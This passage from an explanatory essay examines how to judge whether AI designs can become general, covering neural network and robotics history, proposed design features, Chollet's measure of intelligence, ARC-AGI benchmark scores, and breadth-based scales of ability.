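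Even then, networks lacked enough data and computing power for another two decades. Rosenblatt's best-known machine took its input from 400 photocells. The network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image-recognition contest in 2012 had about 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers. By this stage, developers could make a lot of progress by building larger networks and using more data and computing power, so each success was much better evidence about the next one.

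Suppose someone in 1970 was 30% confident in neural networks. If they thought a working approach would almost certainly have proved itself by then (s = 90%), their confidence would have dropped to 4%, and most of the field behaved roughly this way. But computers were so small that 2% would have been a better value for s, which would have left their confidence at just under 30%. This is easier to see now, but there were clues at the time. Dreyfus and Dreyfus mention that perceptron researchers needed an immense amount of calculation just to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones.

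The history of neural networks shows that an approach can look dead for decades and then succeed. But we can't infer from it how often that happens, or that most neglected approaches are good. People retell this history because neural networks won, whereas hardly anyone writes about an idea that failed in 1965 and would fail again today.

### Robots since 2013

Robots had a worse shortage of data than neural networks did. A language model can learn from text that people have already written, but there was no comparable supply of recordings of what a robot's motors should do. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, names generalisation as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. Robots could already do acrobatics, but even a simple task was hard in a new room with new objects. The paper's model, also called π0.5, is a robot foundation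 model, a large neural network that learns from many tasks and can control a robot in different settings. It could clean a kitchen in a home that wasn't in its training data.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which goes further. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains that during training, the model receives a short command such as "fold the t-shirt" along with instructions for each stage, notes on how fast and how well the demonstration went, and pictures of what an intermediate result should look like. The model can learn even from failed attempts because the notes mark them as failures.

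A single π0.7 model did as well as earlier specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It also folded t-shirts successfully 80% of the time on a two-armed industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried the task by controlling that robot remotely.

It is less clear whether π0.7 can do tasks that nobody prepared it for. It failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer on its own, but succeeded when a person talked it through the steps. Physical Intelligence found only two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some recordings from a public dataset. The Decoder noticed that in one of those recordings, a different robot opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to the test. In its technical report, the company had called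 these recordings "quite different" from what its own robot did. It also argues there that this kind of generalising is essentially combining familiar skills in new ways, but accepts that nobody can be sure which tasks are truly new when the dataset is so large.

The clearest evidence about missing resources comes from Figure, which makes humanoid robots. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure set out to build a huge collection of data on human behaviour, with help from a property company that owns over 100,000 homes. In September 2026, it tested its Helix 2.5 model on tidying a living room, folding and putting away towels, and making a bed in 30 homes the robot had never entered. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the robot completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a comparable model without the human-behaviour data.

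Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* adds that Figure kept the task-specific data and other training conditions the same, so only the human-behaviour data varied. A researcher who had seen only the 9% version might well have decided the approach didn't work. But the test doesn't show that the robot can take on unforeseen chores, because the robot had practised all three tasks elsewhere.

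Companies have also begun to use such robots commercially. The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* reported in March 2026 that Skild AI's general-purpose model would control robots at a Foxconn factory in Houston. Home robots are further behind. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 robot, but a remote human operator may have to help it with unfamiliar or complicated chores.

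Whether this refutes Kennaway depends on which claim about embodiment we consider. If the claim is that a machine must have a body to become intelligent, he was right to reject it, because language models learned to converse, write programs and solve mathematical problems without one. But the 30 years of failure didn't show this. Kennaway gave a better argument in the same thread, which was that people think with their bodies but it doesn't follow that every intelligence must. If the claim is only that building robots is one workable route to AGI, as another commenter suggested, then the robots of 2025 and 2026 are modest evidence for it, and 2013 was too early to dismiss it.

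They are weaker evidence for Brooks's version of embodiment, in which intelligence would grow from sensing and moving. π0.7 is built on Google's Gemma 3 language model, which has 4 billion parameters, and adds a network of 860 million parameters to produce the movements. Much of its general knowledge therefore came from a model without a body.

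## Which features of a design suggest it could become general?

About sixty years passed between the perceptron and GPT-3, and few researchers can wait that long to find out whether an approach works. Several have therefore proposed features to look for in a design while the system is still weak. The most useful ones concern how easily a system takes in new facts and combines its abilities. Lists of parts that a general intelligence supposedly needs are less reliable, because language models became broadly capable without some of those parts.

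### Adding oars to a puzzle

John McCarthy thought human-level AI would need a better way to store facts, because in ordinary life any fact might turn out to matter. In *Elaboration Tolerance* (2003), he used the title phrase to mean how easily someone can modify a set of facts to allow for new phenomena or changed circumstances without starting again.

His main example is an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them. The computer scientist Saul Amarel described each stage of the puzzle with three digits: the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000, and this solution takes 11 crossings:

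331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000

In the first crossing, two cannibals row over and leave three missionaries and one cannibal behind. There are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations of digits, so a student can easily write a program that searches them all.

Now suppose there is one oar on each bank. One person can row with a single oar, but two people need both. We can solve this by sending a cannibal across alone to fetch the second oar, then following the original solution, which takes 13 crossings in all. Amarel's three digits can't record where an oar is, so a programmer would have to add the position of each oar and rewrite the rules for moving. Adding the positions makes 128 combinations.

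McCarthy wanted a program to which people could add the oars in an extra sentence, as they do in English. He sketched one in logic. In this version, people who cross the river end up on the other bank unless something is abnormal, and the oars require one more rule:

number of people in the boat > number of oars in the boat → the crossing is abnormal

The programmer also has to add facts about where the oars are and an action for putting them in the boat, but the existing rules stay the same. This works only with nonmonotonic reasoning, because the new rule overturns the earlier conclusion that any two people can cross.

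McCarthy listed about 20 changes to the puzzle, some harder to make than others. In one, a missionary is Jesus, who can walk on water. McCarthy could edit the rule about the boat's capacity so that it didn't count Jesus, but only because he knew how he had written that rule. He called this "education by brain surgery". He admitted he didn't know how to write a version that would let him make most of the changes by adding sentences.

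Accepting a change to a problem is also different from working out its consequences. McCarthy understood the missionaries and cannibals puzzle with a three-person boat, but he got the answer wrong. He wrote that four of each could cross but five of each couldn't, and Joohyung Lee later showed that five of each can.

Elaboration tolerance is still a good goal, but McCarthy expected to achieve it with a better logical language. Language models got much of it by learning ordinary language, so a user can add the oars by typing a sentence. Early models didn't always use such sentences well. In 2024, several chatbots became known for giving the standard solution to altered river-crossing puzzles, even when the change had made the puzzle trivial.

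### Scaling up and scaling out

A system scales up when it handles harder cases, or more cases, of the same task. It scales out when its abilities also work together with other abilities. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, thought that most researchers were working on scaling up and that general intelligence depended on scaling out. A chess program scales up by beating stronger players, and would scale out if it could also explain its strategy to a weaker player.

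Sloman (2004), in *Architecture of Brain and Mind*, warned that a technique that works for an isolated task might not work once that task is part of a larger system. For example, what people see can help them understand what they hear at any moment, and vice versa. Even a very accurate vision program can't help a speech program halfway through a sentence if it reports nothing until it has finished analysing a picture.

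Sloman's example of an ability that could not scale out came from Freddy, a robot that assembled a toy car in Edinburgh in the early 1970s. If the parts were in a heap and Freddy couldn't recognise them, it looked for something long and thin sticking out, grasped it, and moved it left and right. This usually spread the parts out enough for it to recognise them. Chris Brown, who came up with the trick, knew why it worked, but nothing in Freddy represented the reason, so the robot could not apply the same idea to finding a key under a pile of papers. We could not have learned this by watching Freddy build cars, which is a good reason to inspect a system's design as well as its performance.

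*Long Term Requirements for Cognitive Robotics* (Sloman, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) describes a kind of design that might scale out. An animal that grasps things with its mouth sees much the same pattern each time, because its eyes and mouth move together, but an animal with hands sees many different patterns. The animal with hands has much less to learn if it represents a grasp as two surfaces closing on an object, whatever the surfaces are and however it senses them. What it learns about grasping with one hand then also applies to using two hands, or to watching another animal's jaws. Skills in this form can combine in new ways, much as people can imagine the result of building a wall out of packs of butter.

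Sloman and colleagues also complained that researchers often improved their scores on fixed tests without widening the range of tasks their systems could do. They recommended describing tasks far beyond current robots, then working backwards to easier ones, but conceded that most people find it very hard to describe the advanced tasks in enough detail.

AlphaZero's chess player fails the test of scaling out. Language models do much better, since the same model can translate a recipe, adjust it for ten guests and write a program that prints the shopping list. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 combined a language model with the control of a robot. But it is hard to apply this test to a large neural network by inspecting it, because its developers design the training procedure and have to discover afterwards how the network represents a grasp.

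### Lists of requirements

Other researchers tried to list everything a general intelligence needs. Allen Newell, one of the creators of Soar, published a list of about a dozen requirements in 1980 and revised it in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. He wanted to explain the human mind, so he included requirements that don't apply to machines, such as having arisen through evolution. In 2010, John Laird, who had worked on Soar with Newell, and Robert Wray listed 12 requirements for artificial systems.

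Laird and Wray's list required the system to have a fixed structure for all tasks. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopted the list but allowed the structure to change dramatically over time, as long as the system made the changes without a programmer's intervention. This fits human development better. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, had already objected to treating a mind's structure as fixed, because people's ability to monitor and control their own thinking seems to develop over many years.

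Although the lists differ in wording, they share at least six items:

| Shared requirement | Newell | Laird and Wray, Adams and colleagues | Language models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Flexible behaviour in almost any environment | One system for all tasks, without reprogramming | Largely met, since users can describe a task in words |
| Knowledge | Vast amounts | Large and diverse bodies of it | Met |
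| Symbols | Symbols and abstractions | A symbol system | Models use words, code and equations, but developers did not build in a separate symbol system |
| Limited time | Operation in real time | Both quick and extended deliberation | Largely met, since many models can answer quickly or reason at length |
| Self-knowledge | Self-awareness | Knowledge about one's own thinking | Partly met |
| Learning | Learning from the environment | Varied learning that continues during use | Partly met |

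The clearest gap is in learning. Many chatbots keep notes between conversations and can look things up, but Bakshi points out in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) that these notes are stored outside the network. As of early 2026, models in use did not revise their own weights as they learned new things, whereas a person's understanding changes with experience. Laird and Wray would therefore not have considered the list complete, even though the models could already do a very wide range of work.

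In *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss recommended continuous learning over training in batches, and structures that reorganise themselves over fixed neural networks. He also wanted to reach the level of an animal before attempting language. The developers of language models did the opposite in all three cases. But Voss was right that a general system should learn its knowledge rather than have programmers enter it, as Cyc's staff did.

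Adams and colleagues did not regard their list as final, and expected different approaches to AGI to produce slightly different lists. They also quoted Laird and Wray's warning that a system might meet some of the requirements but be impossible to extend to the others without losing what it already had. For example, a neural network that keeps learning may overwrite its earlier knowledge. A system that meets 10 of the 12 requirements might therefore be close to the goal, or its design might rule out the last two.

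### Parts that only work together

Ben Goertzel, one of Adams's co-authors, has argued that failure in a partial system can be equally misleading. His designs rely on what he calls cognitive synergy, in which separate processes for tasks such as logical inference, learning new procedures and directing attention work on a shared memory. Each process alone would face a combinatorial explosion, but when one gets stuck, another can narrow its search. For example, a robot trying to deduce where its owner left the keys has too many possibilities to consider, but remembering that the owner came in through the kitchen would eliminate most of them.

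If Goertzel is right, a system with most of its parts may perform far worse than we would expect, just as an aeroplane missing one wing can't fly. We would then learn almost nothing about the design from a poor score. Suppose we are 30% confident that a design is sound, and that an unfinished version would score badly 95% of the time if it is sound and 99% of the time if it isn't. A bad score should lower our confidence only to 29%.

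This makes the claim hard to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on a missing part. They could make it testable by predicting which smaller combinations should already help. Suppose a system scores 10 points without parts A and B, and 15 with either one. If the parts simply add up, it should score 20 with both. A score of 20 would therefore count against synergy, while a score of 40 would be good evidence for it. But if supporters expect no effect until every part is in place, the claim can't be disproved until the system is finished.

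There is some small-scale evidence for synergy. In GoodAI's *ToyArchitecture*, one Expert got stuck on a recording that three stacked Experts could replay correctly. But language models were useful long before they were broadly capable, so at least one route to general abilities has produced plenty of measurable progress along the way.

### Tasks that seemed to need general intelligence

Another way to judge a system is to ask whether it can do something that only a general intelligence could do. The Jargon File gives vision and the understanding of natural language as examples of such "AI-complete" problems. Narrower systems have since done several tasks that people put in this category, at least to a useful standard:

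- **Translation.** In 2016, Google Translate began switching to neural networks that did nothing except translate.
- **Recognising objects.** By 2015, neural networks made fewer errors than a trained human volunteer when sorting photographs into the 1,000 categories of a standard contest.
- **Driving.** Waymo has offered the public rides without a human driver since 2020, although only in areas it has prepared for.

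The term "AI-complete" imitates "NP-complete", which has a precise meaning in computer science. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would provably give a fast method for a whole class of others. Nobody has a comparable proof that a machine that translates well could do everything else a person can.

There is still a reasonable argument for the idea. A translator sometimes needs knowledge of the world to choose between two meanings, as in Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen. A writer could make that choice depend on the answer to any problem, even whether an unproved theorem is true, so a machine that translated every possible text perfectly would have to solve all such problems.

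But no human translator can do that either, and ordinary texts rarely require it. Perfect translation may be AI-complete, while a narrow system can still do nearly all the translation people want. Larry Page's "AI-complete" search engine likewise became extremely useful without being able to answer every question. So success at a supposedly AI-complete task is strong evidence of generality only if the test includes the cases that made the task seem so hard.

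### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers put too much of their own understanding into their designs. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built in what they knew about the problem, which helped for a while. Then progress slowed, and more general methods that made better use of growing computing power overtook their systems. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that benefited most from more computing power.

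AlphaZero is a good example of a system that learns knowledge programmers used to write by hand, since it beat a champion chess program without using the features human experts had devised. Language models are an even better example. Winograd wrote SHRDLU's grammar and its knowledge of blocks by hand, while a language model learns far more about both grammar and the world by predicting text.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the requirement lists as instructions for building a machine part by part. It is less of a problem if the lists only describe what a finished system should be able to do. For instance, Laird and Wray required knowledge at different levels of generality, and language models have such knowledge even though no programmer wrote a separate component for each level.

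However, more computing power isn't enough to make every general method practical. Brute-force approximations of AIXI are very general, but they improve far too slowly as computing power increases. Language models also depend on a well-chosen structure. Most use the transformer, a type of neural network that lets each part of a text draw on information from other parts, and that trains efficiently on chips that do many calculations at once. This design makes learning easier without specifying what the network should learn. Sutton's examples also come from fields with plentiful data or a clear way to keep score, which robotics has often lacked.

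Some researchers still expect a better design to make a large difference. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks a loosely brain-inspired system could learn more effectively than even the largest language model. His design, called JEPA, predicts a compressed, abstract version of its data instead of every word or pixel. A system watching a tree in the wind could then predict that the branches will sway without predicting the position of each leaf. This approach still fits Sutton's argument, because JEPA is also a general learning method that could benefit from more computing power.

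### A defence of structural requirements in 2026

Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, went much further than LeCun in July 2026, and argued that no single advance in design could produce AGI. Bakshi lists 23 constraints on general intelligence and examines six in detail:

- symbol grounding, or connecting symbols to things in the world and not just to other symbols;
- causal reasoning, including about what would have happened if someone had acted differently;
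- embodiment;
- cultural transmission, or building on the knowledge of earlier generations;
- institutional intelligence, or taking part in rule-governed systems such as courts;
- incentive compatibility, or dealing with others who have their own aims and private information.

Bakshi borrows from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that some sciences can't be reduced to physics. Money, for example, can be a coin, a banknote or an entry in a computer, so economists' laws about money don't correspond to any simple law about physical objects. Bakshi thinks the 23 constraints are similarly separate, and that progress on one is not in itself progress on the others.

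Even if this is true, a single advance could still help with several of them. A good school may improve both a child's arithmetic and manners, although neither explains the other. Bakshi also reports that GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on most tests of reasoning about other people's thoughts, though other researchers found that models did much worse when they reworded such questions. Developers had not built a special component for social reasoning, so the same general training seems to have produced at least some progress in it as well as in grammar.

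Bakshi deserves credit for stating what would count against the paper. One of its five predictions is that progress in symbol grounding won't carry over to causal reasoning. Bakshi would drop this prediction if scores for the two had a rank correlation above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models tested within a year. But both scores might be higher for some families just because their developers used more computing power. A more informative test would train two otherwise identical models, give only one extra data that connects words to objects, and check whether it also gets better at causal reasoning.

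Another prediction is that no new model will make similar gains in both physical tasks and abstract reasoning with the same weights and no task-specific training. Bakshi says that advances in language models have not led to advances in controlling bodies. π0.7 is evidence against that claim, since it started from a language model. But it doesn't refute the prediction, because Physical Intelligence added a network for movement and trained the system on a lot of robot data.

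Bakshi's main example of progress that failed to transfer is out of date. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to test how efficiently a system learns new rules. Similar models then scored between a few per cent and roughly 20% on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, and the best entry in its 2025 competition scored about 24%. But in February 2026, less than a year after ARC-AGI-2 was released, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on it.

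Bakshi accepts that 17 of the 23 constraints need fuller study, and that the case for calling embodiment and social intelligence necessary is weaker than the case for symbol grounding and causal reasoning. Humans are the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study, so it is hard to tell which human features are essential to general intelligence and which are accidents of our history. Newell had the same difficulty when he wrote his list, as did Laird and Wray when they wrote theirs.

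## How is the generality of an existing system measured?

Researchers can test an existing system instead of inferring its prospects from its design. Some tests measure how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks, and others measure how many kinds of ability it has. The leading AI models have improved greatly on both since 2023, but a high score can overstate a system's generality if its developers prepared it for that kind of test.

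### Skill that developers can buy

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that AI researchers measure the wrong thing when they compare machines with people at chess or video games, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a single task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. Deep Blue's developers relied heavily on built-in knowledge of chess, while AlphaZero's relied on millions of practice games.

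We tend to see skill as a sign of intelligence because in people it usually is. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so someone who plays well must be good at learning, and could probably have learned many other things. A chess program may have no such ability. Chollet therefore thought the AI effect was partly justified. In his view, the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the researchers who wrote it.

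Even intelligence tests have this problem. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in the tests. But a programmer who has seen the puzzles can work out a general solution and write it into the program, so the score may reflect the programmer's intelligence rather than the program's.

Chollet drew a distinction that helps here. System-centric generalisation is success in situations that are new to the system. Developer-aware generalisation is success in situations that are new to both the system and its developers, and it is the kind that matters for strong AI. He also described several degrees of generalisation:

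- **None.** A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation never meets anything new.
- **Local generalisation, or robustness.** The system handles new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs it hasn't seen.
- **Broad generalisation, or flexibility.** The system handles a wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would qualify.
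- **Extreme generalisation.** The system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met before.

In 2019, Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached broad generalisation. He considered humans, and perhaps some other animals, the only examples of extreme generalisation, and he used "generality" to mean extreme generalisation across the tasks people might face. Figure's household robot falls somewhere between local and broad generalisation, since it tidied homes it had never entered but had practised each chore.

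### Chollet's formula

Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training, but each task contributes roughly

value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- The value of the skill depends on the level of performance the tester requires and how much the tester cares about the task.
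- Generalisation difficulty is the proportion of a good solution that is missing from the shortest program that handles the training situations. If that program also works in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing.
- Priors are the part of the solution that the system had before it started learning.
- Experience is the relevant information the system received while learning.

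The set of tasks in the average is the scope, and a system is only general relative to that scope.

Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a card game, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. The developer of the first program wrote most of the strategy into it, so its priors are 0.8 and its experience is 0.2. The second has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.15. If the skill has a value of 1, dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5 for the first program and 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 for the second. By this measure, the second program is four times as intelligent as the first, even though they play equally well.

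Chollet based these quantities on the lengths of the shortest possible programs, as Hutter did with AIXI, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Even rough estimates are hard to make for a language model, because we would have to know how much of its training text was relevant to each task. Chollet therefore designed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI-1.

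### From picture puzzles to unfamiliar games

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as "fill in every enclosed shape", turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on Core Knowledge, the basic ideas about things such as objects and geometry that people develop very early in life, so that the comparison with people is fair. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

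The first large competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports that the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, requires more steps of reasoning, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on the first version. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

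Some of this progress may have come from preparing models for the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that four leading AI companies published ARC-AGI scores for their models in 2025. These companies therefore had a reason to want good scores. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat the process millions of times. A new puzzle will then closely resemble something the model has practised, even if nobody has leaked the answers.

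The Foundation found a clue that something like this had happened. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles in which numbers stood for colours, without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which number meant which colour. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the code ARC-AGI uses. This is strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much the material improved its score. It also doesn't show whether Google included the material on purpose, since many of the puzzles are public and could have been included by accident.

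ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The designers also tried to make the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. They deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them.

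### Scoring by the number of actions

For each level, the score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with a person who is also playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that takes 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores (10/100)² = 1%. Without the square it would score 10%, which the Foundation considered too generous to a system that tries things more or less at random. In an official run, this AI would score zero, because the Foundation saves money by stopping an attempt once it reaches five times the human number of actions. An AI can earn a small bonus for beating the human figure, but the bonus can't make up for levels it never finishes.

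Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Suppose a person needs 10 actions for every level, and an AI completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%, so its score for the game is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%) ÷ 15 ≈ 11%

although it finished three of the five levels.

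The human figure comes from tests in which ten members of the public tried each game. The Foundation ranks everyone who finished a level by how few actions they used and takes the middle person, or the less efficient of the middle two. It first used a stricter standard. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a baseline set by the second-best of the ten players. The Foundation also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people completed each one. An average person might not complete them all.

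Counting actions is a sensible way to measure experience within a game, which is one part of Chollet's formula. It doesn't count the experience a model gained in training, which the Foundation can only try to make irrelevant by choosing unfamiliar games. It also doesn't count computation, because a model can reason for any length of time between moves. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that held the record in September 2026, cost about $26,000 to run on 55 games, or roughly $475 a game. The Foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

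### From below 1% to 81%

Under the standard conditions, every model gets the same short prompt and no tools. It can write notes to itself, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The best scores rose very quickly:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
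| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The last of these figures comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which also gives 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto points out that GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6, scored only 0.43%. He found it odd that a model could help refute a mathematical conjecture yet solve so few of the games, which most people find easy. OpenAI objected in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that commercial developers fit the surrounding software to each model, whereas these conditions are deliberately generic.

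Astra's notes are some of the best evidence that it was figuring out how the games worked. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model invented a shorthand for objects, rules and plans. In one game with sliding parts, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record which parts to move and in what order. In another, it tracked the turn number, its position and direction, and whether it was carrying anything.

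The leading models tended either to fail a game or, once they had grasped its rules, to play it about as efficiently as a person. The Foundation had expected AI systems to need far more actions than people even in the games they solved, so squaring the efficiency matters less for these models than the Foundation anticipated. Their scores depend mostly on how many games they understand.

### A private test of Opus 5

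The jump from 7.8% to 30.2% in July came from Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. ARC Prize attributed its lead to better reasoning. Opus 5 solved five games that no earlier model had solved, and matched or exceeded human efficiency in four of them.

Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's different, private set of puzzle games, in a statistical tie with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

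Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre. A model that has the rules right before its first move has hardly explored anything, so it probably recognised a type of puzzle from its training. A person who has played many puzzle games would do the same. We would call that a skill, but Chollet's formula counts the earlier games as prior experience, which lowers the player's score for intelligence.

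The Witness results don't show what data Anthropic used. They come from one person's benchmark and concern only part of one gain, so we can't use them to dismiss the much higher scores of Astra and Fable 5.2. They do show why researchers need more than one set of unfamiliar games. The ARC-AGI-3 games are still private, but developers have known since March what kind of game to expect, as they would with any format after its release.

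### Measuring breadth instead

A model could learn new games efficiently and still be unable to understand speech or remember yesterday's conversation. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues designed their AGI score to expose such gaps. They took its ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities, and gave each a maximum of 10 points. Many of their tests resemble those psychologists give to people.

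| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores for each ability are more informative than the total. Most of the improvement came from reasoning, mathematics and processing sound and pictures, while neither model could store new long-term memories at all. Equal weights let strength in one ability compensate for weakness in another, which may not happen in practice. For example, an assistant that forgets every project overnight can't make up for it by being better at algebra. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores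 instead of adding them, both models would have scored zero overall because they scored zero on storing memories.

Chollet had advised against this kind of test in 2019. He thought that classifications of human abilities should at most inspire tests for machines, and that a test of generality should leave out abilities people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points, and developers can raise all three scores with training data.

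But someone deciding whether a machine can do a well-educated adult's work needs to know what it can do now, however it learned. An efficient learner that knows nothing would be of little use at first. The ten-ability score is better than Chollet's measure for finding which abilities a system lacks, but worse for predicting how it will cope with something new.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated breadth from skill in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They graded performance on five levels above "no AI", and applied the same grades to both narrow and general systems:

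| Level | Performance | A narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri |
| Expert | Better than at least 90% of skilled adults | Grammarly, a writing checker |
| Virtuoso | Better than at least 99% of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero |

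"Levels of AGI" (2023) rates a system's performance separately from its generality, so AlphaZero can be far better than ChatGPT at some tasks and still be far less general. To count as general, a system has to reach the relevant performance standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper puts ChatGPT at the lowest level of AGI. It doesn't specify which tasks belong in the range or how many count as "most", so two testers could give the same system different levels.

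Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at the Wharton School, applied a similar standard to Fable 5.2 in November 2026. He defined AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He concluded in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model was "almost" AGI. For example, it had turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console from a single request, although he knew of no public instructions for doing so. But it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition also excluded physical work and dealing with other people, which make up much of most jobs, so even a model that clearly met it might not be able to do those jobs.

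### Rating the tasks as well as the systems

A model's exam score depends on the exam as well as the model's ability. The same model might answer 90% of the questions on an easy exam and 30% on a hard one. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by writing 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention, understanding other minds or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or higher.

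A language model used these scales to rate about 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. The researchers then measured how the success of 15 models changed as the demands rose. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model had an ability of 4 in factual knowledge and 2 in spatial reasoning, we would expect it to fail a question that needs level 3 in both. We could make this prediction even for a kind of question the model had never seen.

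When the researchers checked such predictions, the ratings predicted success on unfamiliar tasks better than several alternatives did. They also found that some benchmarks don't measure what they are named for. For example, a reasoning test may require so much specialised knowledge that a good reasoner who lacks it fails.

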